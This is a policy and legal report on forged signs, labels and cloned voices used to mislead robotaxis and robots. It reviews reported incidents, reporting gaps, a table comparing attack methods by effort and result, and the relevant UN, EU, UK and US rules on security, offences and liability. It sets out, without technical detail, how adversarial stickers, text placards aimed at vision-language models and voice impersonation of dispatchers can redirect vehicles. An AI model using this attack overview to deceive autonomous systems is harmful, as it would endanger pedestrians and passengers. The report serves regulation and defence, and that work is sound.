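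The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports and videos, includes a Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. In other entries, a Tesla mistook red letters on a flag for red lights and misread traffic lights that a truck was carrying. The database also lists a British traffic camera that read the words on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, after which officials fined an unrelated person. A robot that relies on a label on the wrong package makes the same kind of mistake.

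Antena 3's *O mașină fără șofer a frânat brusc*, a Romanian news report, describes a driverless car in London that braked for actors pictured on the side of a bus. Antena 3 took the story from a British newspaper, so its report is weaker evidence than Weedman's video.

Vehicles also make the opposite mistake and ignore genuine instructions. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 to update how they handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. California had banned the cars from its freeways earlier that month after several incidents, including one in which a Waymo tried to pass a moving police roadblock. Makers therefore have good reason to make cars more obedient to people at the roadside, despite the risk from impostors.

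### Pranks and deliberate interference

Most of the recent pranks on robotaxis involve no forgery. In September 2026, soon after Tesla introduced its Cybercab robotaxi in Austin, a man hid behind a lamp post and repeatedly jumped in front of one to make it brake. Autovisie's *Tesla Cybercab vs. kinderachtige idioot* describes a video of the prank, and 24 Chasa's *Нова опасна мания в САЩ* reports dozens of similar videos and calls them a social-media trend. The videos are good evidence that people do this, but not of how many do.

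In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They interfered with the cars through their sensors, without breaking into their software. The best-known voice case involved smart speakers rather than robots. In 2017, a Burger King television advertisement included Google's wake phrase and a question about a hamburger, and devices in viewers' homes responded.

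Most documented forgeries come from researchers' tests on production cars or from security demonstrations such as DARKNAVY's on a Unitree robot. In a 2025 press release about Wang and colleagues' tests, UC Irvine stressed that sticker attacks are cheap and easy, although nearly all of the attacks failed.

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of someone using a false sign, label or voice to make a robot or vehicle injure a person. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because the incidents come from news reports, owners' videos and public databases, not from regulators' investigation files. Most involve Teslas and traffic signs, so we can learn very little from them about labels in warehouses or voices in hospitals.

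### What could go unrecorded

A forged sign leaves few traces. The car's log correctly records a stop sign, and the attacker may have removed the sign before anyone investigates. A sticker can pass for graffiti. Hospital staff may assume a swapped label was a packing mistake.

Ordinary errors also make attacks harder to recognize. *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (Woodard, 2026) reports on a study in which Tesla's software misidentified road signs with no attacker involved. An investigator who knows that a car makes such mistakes has less reason to suspect a forgery.

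Reporting rules also leave gaps. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, but this requirement does not cover a car that brakes for a false sign and drives on without a crash. In countries that apply UN rules on vehicle cybersecurity, makers must report new cyber-attacks to the approval authority at least once a year. They do not have to publish those reports, and they can report a forged sign only if they recognise it as an attack.

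If investigators recognised only one attack in ten, the chance of their missing 28 attacks in a row would be about 5% (0.9²⁸). The lack of confirmed cases is therefore better evidence against frequent attacks than against a few.

### Easier ways to stop or redirect a vehicle

Attackers may also have little reason to use forgeries when simpler methods work. The table compares the effort each method takes with what it can achieve.

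| Act | Effort | Likely result | Main drawback for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed stickers | Expertise, a model and tests | A car misses or misreads one sign | The pattern may not work on that car |
| A copy of a real sign | Little expertise | Cars stop or change speed | People can see it and report it |
| Removing a sign | Little expertise | Cars and human drivers miss it | A map may still show it |
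| Standing in front of a vehicle | Almost none | One vehicle stops | The attacker must stay there and may be hurt |
| Telephoning the operator | A convincing story or voice | Whatever the operator can make the vehicle do | The operator may call back to check |

Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, points out that hiding a stop sign from a self-driving car does not guarantee a collision, because the car would still detect crossing traffic and brake. He considers the text attacks by Burbano and colleagues more alarming because they can cause a model to proceed despite a hazard, but he doesn't think they necessarily endanger existing vehicles yet.

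A telephone call could give an attacker more control than a forged sign. Stumpf, in *Don't Get Too Rowdy In A Waymo, Kids*, describes a July 2026 case in which Waymo's staff reported two passengers to the police, then disabled the car and told the passengers it had a fault, which kept them inside until officers arrived. Waymo had contacted the police itself, so its staff had good reason to trust the officers, but the case shows what an impostor could gain by deceiving the same staff with a cloned voice.

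Forgery still has some advantages. Someone who steps in front of a robotaxi stops that one car, but a false sign keeps working after the attacker has left. If 20 robotaxis an hour pass the sign, they will pass it 200 times in ten hours. A false sign or label can also redirect a robot without stopping it, which would be more useful to a thief who wants the medicine the robot is carrying. For someone who only wants to cause a nuisance, jumping in front of a car is easier and more reliable.

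### Vehicle cybersecurity rules

The main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity is UN Regulation No. 155. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the security company VicOne, it has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. The United States does not use the regulation's approval system. The regulation covers road vehicles, so it does not apply to a hospital's delivery robot.

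UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires vehicle makers to assess the risks to each type of vehicle, test its protections and monitor attacks after sale. It defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to "electrical or electronic components". A maker could argue that a forged sign is not such a threat, because it doesn't interfere with any component.

The regulation's list of threats includes false radio messages from other vehicles, false satellite-positioning signals and interference with sensors, but not road signs or cameras. The closest example to a forged sign is a magnet that makes a gearbox sensor give a false reading. Like a sticker in front of a camera, the magnet changes what the sensor measures without changing any software. However, makers must also consider "any other relevant risk", which gives an approval authority grounds to ask about forged signs. GlobalAutoRegs'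 *UN R155* (2023) records that member countries voted in June 2023 to improve the regulation's examples of spoofing, but the current list still does not include signs.

The prescribed protections are better suited to attacks over computer networks than to forged signs on the street. A vehicle must verify that the messages it receives are authentic, but an ordinary metal sign has no digital signature to verify. For manipulated sensors, the regulation prescribes measures against unauthorised access, which would not stop someone from putting up a sign beside the road. It also suggests comparing data from different sources, which a vehicle could do by checking signs against a map.

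Makers often use the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 to meet the regulation. It describes a process for identifying threats and rating how feasible and harmful each would be. An engineer can include a forged sign in that analysis, but the standard sets no required detection rate for signs. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its perception is inadequate. Weedman's billboard fits that description well, but the standard does not cover deliberate cyber-attacks. If a maker gives the two standards to separate teams, neither team might take responsibility for forged signs.

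The US federal government has no equivalent approval rule, but NIST offers voluntary guidance. Its *Use Case Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition* applies the agency's general framework for managing AI risks to systems that read traffic signs, and covers testing before deployment and incident handling.

### The EU's rules on AI and machinery

Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses false inputs more directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs, including through inputs designed to make a model err. A sticker computed to fool a model fits this description even if nobody breaks into the software. A perfect counterfeit fits less clearly, because the model reads it correctly. The article also requires systems to be resilient to errors in their surroundings, and this might cover some counterfeits.

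These duties do not yet apply at the end of 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include traffic management infrastructure, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. They will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

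Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to cars or most robots. Cars have their own approval laws, and the EU only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Omnibus put machinery, which includes most robots, in a similar position. KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety standards, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that this change came at short notice and was long contentious. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, machinery manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add comparable requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

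The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and until then makers work under the older Machinery Directive. The new regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazardous situation. That wording is not limited to software intrusions, so it could cover a false sign that sends a robot towards a staircase. It less clearly covers a false sign that sends a robot delivering medicine safely to the wrong ward, because the danger then comes from the medicine rather than the machine.

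The AI Act already requires providers of systems that generate synthetic speech, including cloned voices, to mark their output so that software can recognise it as synthetic. Providers with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Attackers can still use generators that don't follow the rule.

### Offences

Ordinary road law covers many forged signs without mentioning robots. In England and Wales, section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to put something on or over a road, or to interfere with traffic equipment, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. That could cover a forged sign or a sticker on a real one. It may be harder to apply to a faint sticker that people can read through, because a court would have to decide whether the danger was obvious to someone who could still see the correct sign. The offence of tampering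 with a vehicle's mechanism fits poorly, since the forger never touches the car.

In California, where many robotaxis operate, state law makes it illegal to attach material to an official traffic sign without authority. It is also illegal to display an unofficial sign in view of a highway if it imitates an official one or attempts to direct traffic. The second rule could cover a placard written for a vision-language model, even if it looks nothing like a road sign.

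Computer-crime laws are less certain to apply. The UK's Computer Misuse Act refers to unauthorised acts "in relation to a computer", and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers someone who transmits information or a command and intentionally causes damage. A prosecutor could argue that a printed order falls under them, but both laws fit hacking more naturally.

Fraud law is better suited to theft with a false label or a cloned voice. The UK's Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements made to a machine that responds to communications, even if no person is involved. Someone who dishonestly used a clone of the pharmacist's voice to obtain medicine from a robot could therefore commit fraud.

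### Who pays when a robot obeys a forgery?

The forger is responsible for the harm he intended and usually for harm he could have foreseen. But the victim may never find him, or he may be unable to pay, so the victim may claim against the maker or operator of the robot or vehicle.

If a car that is legally allowed to drive itself causes an accident while doing so, Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires its insurer to compensate the people injured. An injured pedestrian does not have to prove that the detector was badly designed. After paying, the insurer can try to recover the money from the forger, the maker or anyone else responsible.

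In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software. If a defective product and a third party together cause the damage, the maker remains fully liable to the victim, although it may recover money from the third party. The victim must still show that the product was defective. A maker can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but researchers have published attacks on sign recognition for years. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises machinery makers to consider the state of science and technology in their risk assessments to avoid liability. In the United States, liability depends mainly on state law, and one question is whether the maker should have foreseen the forger's act.

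The kind of fake would probably affect who bears the loss:

| Forgery | Strongest claim besides the one against the forger | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| A sticker misleads the car, but a person could read the sign | Against the maker, for unsafe perception | No affordable protection would have worked |
| A perfect counterfeit also deceives human drivers | Against the maker, if the car ignored a reliable map | A careful driver would have made the same mistake |
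| Text on a wall changes a robot's destination | Against the maker, for letting unverified text change a task | The hospital switched off a required confirmation |
| A cloned voice persuades the dispatcher | Against the operator, for failing to confirm the request | The dispatcher followed a reasonable procedure |

These are inferences from general rules, not rulings on forged signs. A court would also need evidence of what the robot's cameras and microphones picked up. UN Regulation No. 155 requires vehicles to provide data for analysing attempted and successful attacks, but it does not specifically require them to save a picture of every sign. Without the picture, it may be hard for a victim to prove that the sign was forged, or for the manufacturer to prove that the car read it correctly.
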